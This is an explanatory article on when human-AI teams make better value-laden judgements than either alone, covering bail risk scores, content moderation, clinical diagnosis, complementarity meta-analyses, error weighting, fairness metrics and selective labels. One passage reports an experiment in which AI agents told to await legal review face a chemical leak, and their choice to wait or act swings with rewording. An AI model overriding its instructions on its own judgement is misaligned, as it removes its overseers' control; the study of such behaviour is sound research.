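# When human-AI teams make better ethical judgments than either alone

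## Human-AI teams and decisions that depend on values

A human-AI team is any arrangement in which a person's judgement and an AI system's output both affect one decision. A judge who uses a risk score to set bail is part of one. Hospitals, online platforms and AI developers also use such teams, usually assuming that the pair decides better than either would alone. Researchers have tested that assumption in hundreds of experiments, but mostly on questions with a right answer, whereas a bail decision also depends on values.

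Some American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, a points system that predicts how people will behave between arrest and trial. Researchers tested it in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. APPR, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, explains in *How the PSA Works* that the estimate of whether someone will miss court depends on four facts: a charge already pending at the time of arrest, any prior conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years, and a missed hearing more than two years ago. The points convert to a scale from 1 to 6, and a second scale covers the chance of a new arrest. The PSA is far simpler than a language model, but with either one the judge must decide what to do with an estimate that is not her own.

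Whether a defendant will return to court is a question of fact. Nobody knows the answer when the judge decides, but if the judge releases him, it will become known.

APPR leaves local policymakers to decide how much risk justifies bail, monitoring or jail. They draw up a grid that matches risk scores to conditions of release. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a score of 1 on both scales corresponded to a success rate of roughly 90 per cent in the places where researchers developed the tool. Whether a failure rate of roughly 10 per cent is low enough to send someone home without conditions cannot be determined from the score. Policymakers must also decide how to handle awkward cases, such as a person with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge. He will score very low, but many jurisdictions choose to have judges consider stricter conditions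 for him.

In *Dangerous Defendants*, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson asks what statistical risk of future crime justifies short-term detention, if any does. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson found nothing close to a consensus answer, so they asked members of the public to compare the harms directly. The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, and a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault. In studies of one widely used risk tool, 2.5 per cent of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail forty such people for a month each to prevent one violent offence. On the median respondent's scale, jailing them would do as much harm as forty aggravated assaults. Someone who gives less weight to the liberty of the accused can accept the same 2.5 per cent and still favour detention,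 and a more accurate score would not resolve that disagreement.

### Terms

A decision is value-laden if its quality depends on how someone weighs harms, rights or interests, as well as on whether they get the facts right. Bail decisions are value-laden even though they depend partly on predicting what the defendant will do if released.

Many institutions require a human in the loop for decisions that depend on values, meaning that a person must make, approve or be able to stop each decision an AI system contributes to. Some laws require a version of this. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) defends the principle by arguing that an AI system cannot bear responsibility for harm, so authority over value trade-offs has to stay with people who can. This argument is about who may legitimately decide, and it could be correct even if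 the person makes the decisions worse, so the team's performance needs separate evidence.

People often confuse two standards for judging a human-AI team. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69 per cent. This is augmentation but not complementarity, because the AI helped people a great deal but was still more accurate alone.

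The standard that matters depends on the alternatives. If the law requires a judge to decide, the useful comparison is between judges with and without the AI's score, and augmentation is enough. If an institution adds a person because it expects better decisions than the AI would make alone, it is relying on complementarity, whether or not it has tested for this.

There are three basic ways to build a team:

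- **Combining:** the person and the AI judge the same case separately, and a fixed rule merges their answers.
- **Routing:** a rule decides, case by case, whether to use the person's answer or the AI's.
- **Advising:** the person sees the AI's output and then decides.

The judge who uses a risk score is an example of the third arrangement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) notes that the weak point of this arrangement is that the person has to tell good advice from bad.

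### The experiments up to 2023

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard reference on whether teams achieve complementarity. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. These yielded 370 effect sizes, because one experiment can test several versions of a team. Each experiment had to report how well the person alone, the AI alone and the team performed.

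To compare an experiment on diagnosis with one on house prices, they converted every result to Hedges' g:

g = J × (team's mean score − baseline's mean score) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that offsets a bias in small samples. A positive g means the team did better than the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean the team scored 2.3 points below its baseline.

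| Comparison | Effect sizes | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against people alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Team against the better of the two, creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Team against the better of the two, where people were stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
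| Team against the better of the two, where the AI was stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the experiments found augmentation but not complementarity. Teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone on decision tasks, where participants picked from a set of options or gave a number. Bail decisions are of this kind. Teams seemed to do better than either alone on tasks that involved creating content, but that estimate rests on 34 effect sizes and the true gain could be zero. The evidence that the two kinds of task differ is stronger (p = 0.006).

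The last two rows matter most for anyone designing a team. Teams did better than either people or the AI alone when the people were stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Cabrera, Perer and Hong also ran their experiment on bird photographs, with an AI that was again 73 per cent accurate. People alone scored 81 per cent, and the team scored 90. Departing from the AI's answer therefore gained the team 17 correct answers per hundred for birds and lost it 4 per hundred for hotel reviews. The explanation fits these numbers but remains a hypothesis that the meta-analysis did not test.

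These averages are a poor guide to how any single design will perform, because an estimated 97.7 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance (the I² statistic). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, so the meta-analysis is almost entirely about AI as an adviser.

Evidence on the other arrangements was limited or came from other studies. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. The supplement to the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, by Hemmer and colleagues, in which a model kept the images on which it predicted it would be more confident than a person and sent the rest to people. That team got 84 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for people alone and 75 per cent for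 the AI alone. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues consider complementarity well documented when a statistical rule merges independent judgements.

Berger and colleagues also re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical experiment gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. It lasted one session, with a median of 30 cases, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, though its interval included zero. No experiment deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may account for this. If feedback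 does prove necessary, it will be hard to provide for decisions that depend on values. A judge may learn months later that a defendant missed his hearing, but no comparable event will show her whether she gave his liberty the right weight.

### Newer systems and the same average

The newest of these experiments is more than three years old, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the pooled results mostly describe simple classifiers from before today's leading language models. For 65 of the 370 effect sizes, researchers simulated the AI's output instead of using a working AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the average effect for teams, compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, rose from −0.56 for 2020 and −0.47 for 2021 to 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have guessed that the losses were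 disappearing.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. They used AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the data. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Results were better when the person and the AI divided the work, an association that Vaccaro and colleagues treat as exploratory.

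The second figure deserves less confidence than the first. It comes from only 54 of 451 experiments, because the rest never measured the AI alone and so could not test for complementarity. The pipeline may also have made mistakes that its makers' small audits missed. It accepts only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the systems studied are probably well behind current ones. Still, two nearly separate bodies of research point to the same conclusion, and a narrower meta-analysis agrees with them. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites this analysis, by Liu and colleagues, of 52 health-care studies in which AI generally helped clinicians, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

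Better AI may make complementarity harder to reach. As systems improve, more tasks move into the last row of the table, where the AI outperforms people and their involvement lowered the score. This extrapolates from the older data and assumes that people will keep using advice as they did then.

Neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about values. The 2024 set included tasks such as classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients, according to MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024). Few of the tasks depended on values. Researchers usually scored them on a single measure such as accuracy, which counts every error the same. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that in decisions such as bail and radiology, it may be worth including people if they catch a few rare but terrible errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. For the judge, the pooled results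 are relevant to the forecast, but they don't show whether a team weighs liberty against safety any better than she would alone.

Exceptions are not rare. Among 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored on accuracy, the team outperformed the better of the human and the AI in 140 (44 per cent), though many of those leads may be noise. Teams can also do better than an AI that is stronger than the average person. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone answered 71 per cent of questions correctly, more than the average person did, but people working with it scored higher still. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

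It is fairly clear that the person and the AI must go wrong on different cases, since neither can correct a mistake they both make. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that combining separate judgements appears to work when the two sides' decisions are uncorrelated. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives exactly how the errors must relate, and finds that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on a range of real forecasting questions. The team also needs a way to pick out the right answer when the two disagree, and for a value-laden decision somebody first has to say what the right answer is.

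## Settling what counts as a better judgement

Researchers score a person, an AI system or a team by comparing each decision with an answer they treat as correct. For value-laden decisions, they usually take that answer from a later outcome, an expert panel or written policy, or the people affected. They may also check whether the decider treats different groups equally, or grade the reasons given. These standards can conflict, so a team may do better than a person alone by one standard and worse by another.

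### Later outcomes

A later outcome is an appealing standard because neither the judge nor the AI's makers choose it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used this standard in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to analyse the Dane County trial. For missed hearings, releasing a defendant on a signature alone was correct if he came back to court, and cash bail was correct if he would have missed court after such a release. Nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under the decision the judge did not take (the selective labels problem), so the analysis could compare deciders but not mark each bail decision right or wrong.

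This definition does not account for whether bail prevents a defendant from missing court. Setting bail counts as correct even for defendants who would miss court with or without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a fuller definition would require stronger assumptions.

The recorded outcome can also differ from the one the court cares about. Courts want to prevent crime, but their records show arrests. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods 40 of every 100 people released go on to offend, and that police catch half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The records will show 20 rearrests per hundred people in the first and 10 in the second. A tool that rates people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky will match these records, even though people from both neighbourhoods offend at the same rate. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything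 but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) works through a simplified model of this problem. A tool that used more information, including where people live, predicted rearrest better than a simple one, but under some assumptions it predicted actual offending worse. Under those assumptions, a study that scored the two tools on rearrest would favour the one that was worse at predicting offending.

### How much each error counts

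Even a perfect record of outcomes does not settle which decider is better. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 arrestees, 200 would miss court if released. Decider A wrongly releases 50 of them and needlessly imposes bail on 200 other people. Decider B wrongly releases 100 and needlessly imposes bail on 80. B makes 180 errors and A makes 250, so B is more accurate (82 per cent against 75), but A wrongly releases half as many people.

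Now let a wrong release count r times as much as a needless bail. A's errors cost 50r + 200 and B's cost 100r + 80, so A is better when

50r + 200 < 100r + 80, which means r > 2.4.

Accuracy cannot show whether r is above 2.4, because it treats r as 1. A court that released everybody would make only 200 errors, so it would be more accurate than A. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give a more extreme example in *Man and Machine*. If fewer than 5 per cent of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95 per cent accurate. With the numbers above, the best policy depends on r as follows.

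| Value of r | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Release everyone |
| 0.8 to 2.4 | Decider B |
| 2.4 to 12 | Decider A |
| Above 12 | Impose bail on everyone |

The ratio also affects whether a team achieves complementarity. Suppose A is a judge, B is an AI system, and the two together wrongly release 70 people and needlessly impose bail on 130. The team makes 200 errors, more than the AI alone, so a study that only counted errors would report no complementarity. But the team beats both the judge and the AI if r is between about 1.7 and 3.5. Some findings in the meta-analyses might therefore change if errors were weighted differently.

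Ben-Michael and colleagues left open how much a needless bail should count relative to a missed court date or a new violent offence, and asked which ratios would favour the judge over automatic use of the PSA's recommendation. On interim data, the judge did better on missed court dates if a needless bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. For new violent offences the threshold was 0.35, so the judge did better if a violent offence counts no more than about 2.9 times as much as a needless bail. Beyond those limits the data could not show which was better, so the question remains open for the many people who would give a violent offence well over 2.9 times the weight of a needless bail.

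The median respondent in Stevenson and Mayson's survey also rated three days in jail as bad as being robbed, which gives one way to estimate the ratio. But r doesn't have a single value for bail, since some defendants pay and go home the same day while others stay in jail for weeks.

### Written policies and expert panels

A written policy gives an answer for every case, including those whose outcomes will never be known. Outsiders can also use it to check whether a decision-maker treats similar cases alike. But having a written policy doesn't show whether the policy is good.

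The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, describes a case where this mattered in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*. In early 2025 a Facebook user mocked a politician's supporters as "tugeges", which Meta had added to its slur list a year earlier as an insult to the Kikuyu, Kenya's largest ethnic group. Meta's automated system removed the comment, and a moderator rejected the user's appeal. The Board found that both had followed Meta's guidance, but that the word should not have been on the list by then, because many Kenyans used it to criticise blind political loyalty. Meta dropped the word from the list and restored the comment five months after the user posted it. A study that used the slur list as its reference answer would have scored both mistaken decisions as correct.

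Better drafting would not remove the problem entirely. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same words can mean different things in different communities.

Expert panels can handle cases that a policy's writers did not foresee, but the answer then depends on who sits on the panel. Opinion on "tugeges" varied even among Kenyan institutions. The national cohesion commission warned that the word dehumanises people but did not call it hate speech, while a coalition for free expression defended its use as political commentary. Researchers who test AI systems on moral questions face the same difficulty. *Position* (2026), a paper on such tests, notes that there is no shared record of what each moral theory requires, so each team builds its own for its benchmark. An AI system that matches one team's experts could therefore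 fail when tested against another's.

### The people affected

For some decisions, the people who bear the consequences are the obvious authorities. For example, whether a post demeans a group depends partly on how the group's members take it, and no outcome or policy captures that directly. But members often disagree, and most datasets keep only the majority's answer.

For the HateXplain dataset, three paid raters labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the raters split on 48.7 per cent of the posts used for training. The raters had also highlighted the words behind their choice, and the paper compares these highlights on posts where the only dispute was between hate speech and offensive. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels, 58.2 per cent had more than half of their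 highlighted words in common, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. Many raters apparently saw the same evidence but drew the line in a different place. With three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, the data cannot rule out carelessness or other noise, or show whether the differences follow cultural lines.

Scoring an AI system against the majority label hides the disagreement among raters. A classifier trained on majority labels matched them on about 80 per cent of the undisputed posts and 58 per cent of the disputed ones. A standard evaluation would count the whole gap as error, although on a disputed post the classifier may have matched the outvoted rater's judgement.

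Recruiting raters from the group that a slur targets does not guarantee a shared reading. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 raters from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 0.8 is considered high. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so the results are weak evidence about these communities as a whole.

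The right label for a post can depend on who wrote it, and a single label per post cannot record that. Chance and colleagues therefore asked each rater to judge every post twice, once supposing that the author belonged to the group and once supposing that the author did not. The raters in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) also judged each post both ways.

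When a platform overlooks a minority's reading, people lose speech that matters to them. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta removed and later restored. One was an Indian video about Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary, whose name includes a word that others have long used as a caste insult and that many Dalits have reclaimed. The Board's decision does not attribute the removal to majority labels. But if two of three raters knew the word only as an insult, the majority label would be hate speech, and an AI system that removed the video would be scored as correct.

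### Equal treatment across groups

Two decision-makers can make the same number of errors but distribute them very differently across groups. Fairness measures capture this difference, but they conflict with one another. Equalised odds requires each group to have the same error rates. Among people who would miss court, the same share of each group must get bail, and the same must hold among people who would return. Predictive parity requires that, among people who get bail, the same share of each group would miss court.

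Suppose decider A handles two groups of 1,000 arrestees with different base rates, the share of people who would miss court. As before, A imposes bail on 75 per cent of those who would miss court and 25 per cent of those who would return.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court if released | 200 | 400 |
| Needed bail and got it | 150 | 300 |
| Got bail needlessly | 200 | 150 |
| Share of bail decisions that were needed | 43% | 67% |

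Equalised odds holds exactly and predictive parity fails. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. If p is the base rate, t the share of people who would miss court and get bail, and f the share of people who would return and get bail anyway, then the share of bail decisions that were needed is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

When t and f are the same for both groups, this share rises with p, so the two groups can have the same share only if their base rates are equal or f is zero, meaning that nobody gets bail needlessly. A decider who never imposes bail on anyone who needs it also satisfies the equation, but trivially. If release decisions must be equally well founded too, a useful decider can meet all the requirements only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) credits closely related results to Kleinberg and colleagues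 and to Chouldechova, both from 2017.

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that a weaker demand can be met: predictive parity is compatible with equal treatment of those who would miss court if the other error rate is allowed to differ. In the example, A would have to cut needless bail in group 1 from 200 people to 75. Bail decisions would then be equally well founded in both groups, but a person who would have returned to court would face a 9 per cent chance of needless bail in group 1 and 25 per cent in group 2. Which of these inequalities is worse is a moral question.

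Statistical parity, a third measure, requires only that each group receives bail at the same rate. Bargh (2026) explains in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that many legal and professional frameworks adopt this measure because it needs no reference answer. But it ignores real differences in behaviour. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a score can satisfy both statistical parity and equal error rates only if base rates are equal or the score is useless as a predictor.

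Measures that use a reference answer inherit its faults. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) first compared people in Harris County, Texas, who had similar arrest histories, and found only modest racial bias in risk tools. But if police make arrests for a larger share of one group's offences, people with the same arrest record will have offended at different rates, and the comparison can hide bias. The paper therefore used national surveys to estimate how many offences never led to an arrest. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) strongly indicates, but does not prove, that racial bias in arrests causes the bias in data from COMPAS, a commercial risk score. All of these measures also measure only the gap between groups, so a decision-maker who treats everyone equally badly can pass.

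### The reasons given

A judge can reach a good decision by luck, or for a reason she would be ashamed to state. Grading her reasons can expose this, and it also gives a way to compare judgements when two decisions are both defensible. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes earlier work that scores how well an AI system identifies, weighs and combines the relevant considerations, with ethicists as the baseline. But good reasoning from false premises can still lead to harm, and the stated reasons may have had little to do with the decision.

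Libert and colleagues' own experiment suggests how this could mislead a grader. They gave nine leading AI models three simulated jobs. In one, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site detects a growing chemical leak. Its instructions tell it to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts and figures, and ran each version a hundred times at each of five levels of severity. At a single level, rewording alone changed how often a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points. The researchers scored only the choices, but a grader who read one run might find an excellent argument for acting, based on the size of the leak, without knowing that the model would have waited if the same facts had been worded differently.

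### If moral questions have no right answers

A more basic objection to all these standards is that if moral questions have no right answers, no team can be better at answering them. Serious philosophical positions support the premise. On one view, moral judgements express attitudes or desires rather than beliefs, so they cannot be true as a forecast can. Moral error theory holds that they do express beliefs about moral facts, but that no such facts exist. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) discusses both views and expresses doubt that existing theories would fit the moral judgements of a future AI system.

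Disagreement alone is weak evidence for the premise, since people also disagree about questions that have answers, such as whether a defendant will return to court. Even if the premise is true, many comparisons between deciders still make sense.

**Consistency.** Suppose a judge sets bail on Monday for a defendant with a 30 per cent chance of missing court, and on Tuesday releases one who has a 45 per cent chance but is otherwise similar in every relevant way. Swapping the two decisions would have cut the chance of a needless bail from 70 to 55 per cent and the chance of a wrong release from 45 to 30 per cent, which is an improvement for any positive value of r.

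Inconsistency also shows up in practice. In an Oversight Board case about an Arabic term for gay people, Meta reviewed the same post six times. According to the copy of the decision in CYRILLA, an online database, the first five reviewers, all fluent in Arabic, successively left the post up, removed it, restored it, removed it again and upheld the removal. Meta finally concluded that the post broke no rule. Whichever view of slurs is right, those five reviewers can't all have applied the policy correctly.

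Libert and colleagues propose tests of this kind for AI systems. A model's choices should stay the same when a scenario is reworded, should not switch back and forth as a single harm grows, and should not look random. The model should also never pick an option if everyone affected considers another one better and the authorities permit that one. None of the nine models met these conditions in all three scenarios. Libert and colleagues rightly call the conditions a floor, because consistent judgments can still be bad, as when a judge jails everyone. They also acknowledge that the last condition is itself a moral commitment, though one that few people would reject.

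People with opposed values can agree that one judgement is better than another when it gets the relevant facts right. Meta and the Oversight Board needed to find out how Kenyans were using the word "tugeges", not settle a moral dispute about it. Someone who wants to protect the Kikuyu from abuse gains nothing when a platform deletes ordinary political mockery. The same applies to forecasts. A decider who wrongly released only 50 people and needlessly imposed bail on only 80 would beat both A and B at every positive ratio, whichever error people thought was worse.

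**Agreed constraints.** Institutions often accept rules that rank decisions, whether or not those rules reflect any moral truth. Stevenson and Mayson read American law as requiring that pretrial detention prevent more harm than it inflicts, and as forbidding courts to discount the detainee's suffering because he is probably guilty. A team that discounts it does worse by standards the court already accepts. Such rules vary. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, note that some states direct judges to consider both missed hearings and new crimes, while others focus on missed hearings alone. The rules are also incomplete. Courts interpret the Constitution as permitting detention when safety outweighs liberty, but it does not specify how to weigh the two.

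**Judgements that survive reflection.** People revise their moral views when they notice that a principle they hold conflicts with a judgement they have made. The philosopher John Rawls called the end point of such revision reflective equilibrium. A judgement that someone would abandon after learning the facts and considering similar cases is worse by their own standards, even if no other standard exists. The jail survey encouraged a little of this reflection by asking respondents to imagine themselves as both the detainee and the crime victim. Their answers were very consistent across race, gender and class, and people who had been in jail or suffered a crime answered similarly. So views about the ratio may be less arbitrary than the objection suggests, although the survey did not test whether they would change after further argument.

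These replies do not fully answer the objection. Two judges may be consistent, well informed, faithful to the law and reflective, and still choose different ratios. A judge who sets r at 2 will conclude that the earlier team, which wrongly releases 70 people and needlessly imposes bail on 130, is better than both A and B. One who sets r at 5 will prefer A, and none of the replies shows that either judge is mistaken. The same is true of someone who prefers equalised odds to predictive parity, or of two members of a community who know the full context of a post and still disagree about it. Researchers can report both kinds of error and the range of ratios over which each decider does best, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did, but someone with the authority to choose a ratio has to do so.

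## Measuring the person, the AI and the team on the same cases

A team achieves complementarity when it scores higher than both the person alone and the AI alone. To test for this, researchers need at least those three scores, taken from the same cases or from cases matched for difficulty, and marked against the same reference answers.

The cases need to be the same because some are much harder than others. Suppose radiologists read 95 per cent of routine scans and 75 per cent of difficult ones correctly, while an AI system reads 90 and 60 per cent correctly. If a hospital gives the AI the routine scans and the radiologists the difficult ones, the AI will score 90 per cent and the radiologists 75, although the radiologists are better at both.

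### Studies that never score the AI alone

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) note that researchers who find teams outperforming individuals often don't check whether the teams also outperform the AI alone. Such results show augmentation, but readers can easily mistake them for proof of complementarity.

In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, readers did better with AI assistance than without it, but the AI alone outperformed both groups. Without the AI-alone score, the study would have shown only the readers' improvement, which would have been misleading.

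*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* defends comparing only physicians with and without AI, on the grounds that regulators require human oversight. Augmentation, meaning that the team outperforms the human alone, is then the standard that matters, as it is when the law requires a judge to decide. But without results for the AI alone, a hospital cannot learn whether the physician's involvement made the AI's diagnoses better or worse.

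### The four-way table

Once researchers have the person's unaided answer and the AI's answer on every case, they can sort the cases into four groups. Here is a made-up example:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 67% | 8% |
| **Person wrong** | 13% | 12% |

The person and the AI are both right on 67 per cent of cases. Only the AI is right on another 13 per cent, which brings its total to 80 per cent, and only the person is right on another 8 per cent, which brings their total to 75 per cent. The 8 per cent is called the opportunity, and the 13 per cent is called the risk of wrong override. Both measures come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026).

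A perfect chooser would pick the right answer whenever either party had it, and would fail only on the 12 per cent of cases that both get wrong. Write b for the share both get right, h for the opportunity and a for the risk of wrong override. Then

- person's accuracy = b + h
- AI's accuracy = b + a
- ceiling = b + h + a = AI's accuracy + h

The perfect chooser gains h over the AI and a over the person, so its gain over the better party is the smaller of h and a. Here that is 8 points, which puts the ceiling at 88 per cent.

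The two accuracy scores aren't enough to calculate the ceiling. With a person at 75 per cent and an AI at 80, the opportunity could be anywhere from zero, if the person is right only when the AI is too, to 20 per cent, if they are never wrong on the same case. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 5 per cent of cases (0.25 × 0.20) and the ceiling would be 95 per cent. In the example, both are wrong far more often than that, as they would be if some cases were hard for everyone.

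Real people are not perfect choosers. Suppose the person sees the AI's answer before deciding, and keeps it whenever she agrees. She corrects 60 per cent of the AI errors she could correct, but overrides 40 per cent of the AI answers she would have got wrong. The team's accuracy is

80 + (0.6 × 8) − (0.4 × 13) = 79.6 per cent,

slightly below the AI alone. She settled 60 per cent of the disagreements correctly, which beats tossing a coin. But the AI was right in 13 of every 21 disagreements, so she would have settled 62 per cent correctly by always giving in. To beat the AI, she would have to correct more than 65 per cent of its correctable errors, or keep her wrong overrides below 37 per cent.

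Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that if a team always keeps an answer the person and the AI agree on, it achieves complementarity exactly when the person corrects the AI more often than she wrongly overrides it and the AI corrects her more often than it misleads her. They then examined seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and made a final decision. Three teams achieved complementarity, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern.

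One of the failures, a study of knee MRI scans, looks much like the example above. The radiologists scored 76 per cent alone, the AI 80 and the team 77.

| First answers | Readings | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 958 | 947 |
| Only the radiologist right | 223 | 202 |
| Only the AI right | 284 | 46 |
| Both wrong | 83 | 1 |

Someone who always chose the correct answer when either the radiologists or the AI had it would have scored 95 per cent. The radiologists corrected 91 per cent of the AI errors they could correct, but they also overrode the AI in 84 per cent of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong on their own.

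In each of the four studies without complementarity, clinicians kept their first answer in more than two-thirds of their disagreements with the AI. They did worse than the AI because they rejected too much of its good advice. They may have been more stubborn because they had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, and are evidence against the "dominance trap" they suspect, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

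### Accuracy where the AI is right and where it is wrong

A person's overall score can rise with AI help even though she catches fewer of the AI's mistakes. This happens in the made-up example:

| | Cases the AI gets right | Cases the AI gets wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 84% | 40% | 75% |
| Person with AI | 94% | 24% | 79.6% |

The last column shows an improvement of 4.6 points. But if the institution employs her to catch the AI's errors, she has become worse at her job, and only the middle column shows this.

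Reporting the two rates separately also helps predict what will happen if the AI becomes less reliable, for instance when a hospital starts using it on a different group of patients. If the AI were wrong on 40 per cent of cases and the person's rates stayed the same, her score would be slightly lower with its help (65.7 per cent) than without it (66.3 per cent). *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that researchers can establish complementarity only after the decisions are made, and that current definitions don't specify how robust it must be to such changes.

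*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* splits the results of an earlier experiment in this way. In it, 1,621 people answered questions either alone or with advice and explanations from an AI they could not converse with. On average, the teams did better than either people or the AI alone, but on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. Nearly all of their gains came from accepting correct advice, and they achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. After the researchers allowed for the chance that other questions would have given different results, the teams' advantage over both people and the AI held up on two sentiment tasks but not on a logical reasoning task.

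A single table can also hide differences between kinds of error. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a bowel blockage in children's X-rays. The AI alone detected 81.7 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 81.7 per cent of the other children. With its help, the radiologists detected only 47.6 per cent of cases but cleared 93 per cent of the other children. Among 1,000 children of whom 100 had the blockage, the radiologists with AI help would miss about 34 more cases than the AI alone and raise about 102 fewer false alarms. They would do better than the AI only if a missed case counted less than three times as much as a false alarm, and few parents would accept that weighting.

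### Selective labels

Every figure so far depends on researchers knowing the right answer for each case. Often they can observe an outcome for only some of the decisions, which is the selective labels problem described earlier for bail.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and an AI system would have detained 100 of those 800. Of those 100 people, 45 missed court and 55 returned, so the AI would have avoided 45 of the judge's errors and made 55 new ones. The AI would also have released 60 of the people she detained, and nobody knows whether they would have returned. If all 60 would have, the AI makes 50 fewer errors than the judge. If none would have, it makes 70 more. A study that scored only the people she released would count 10 more errors for the AI than for the judge, because it would leave out everyone she detained needlessly.

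The usual remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar people who were released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail even when the records contain all the relevant information. If judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to learn from. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the problem gets worse when the judge sees something that isn't in the records. If two defendants have identical records but the judge released only the one whose employer vouched for him, his return to court is weak evidence that the other would have returned.

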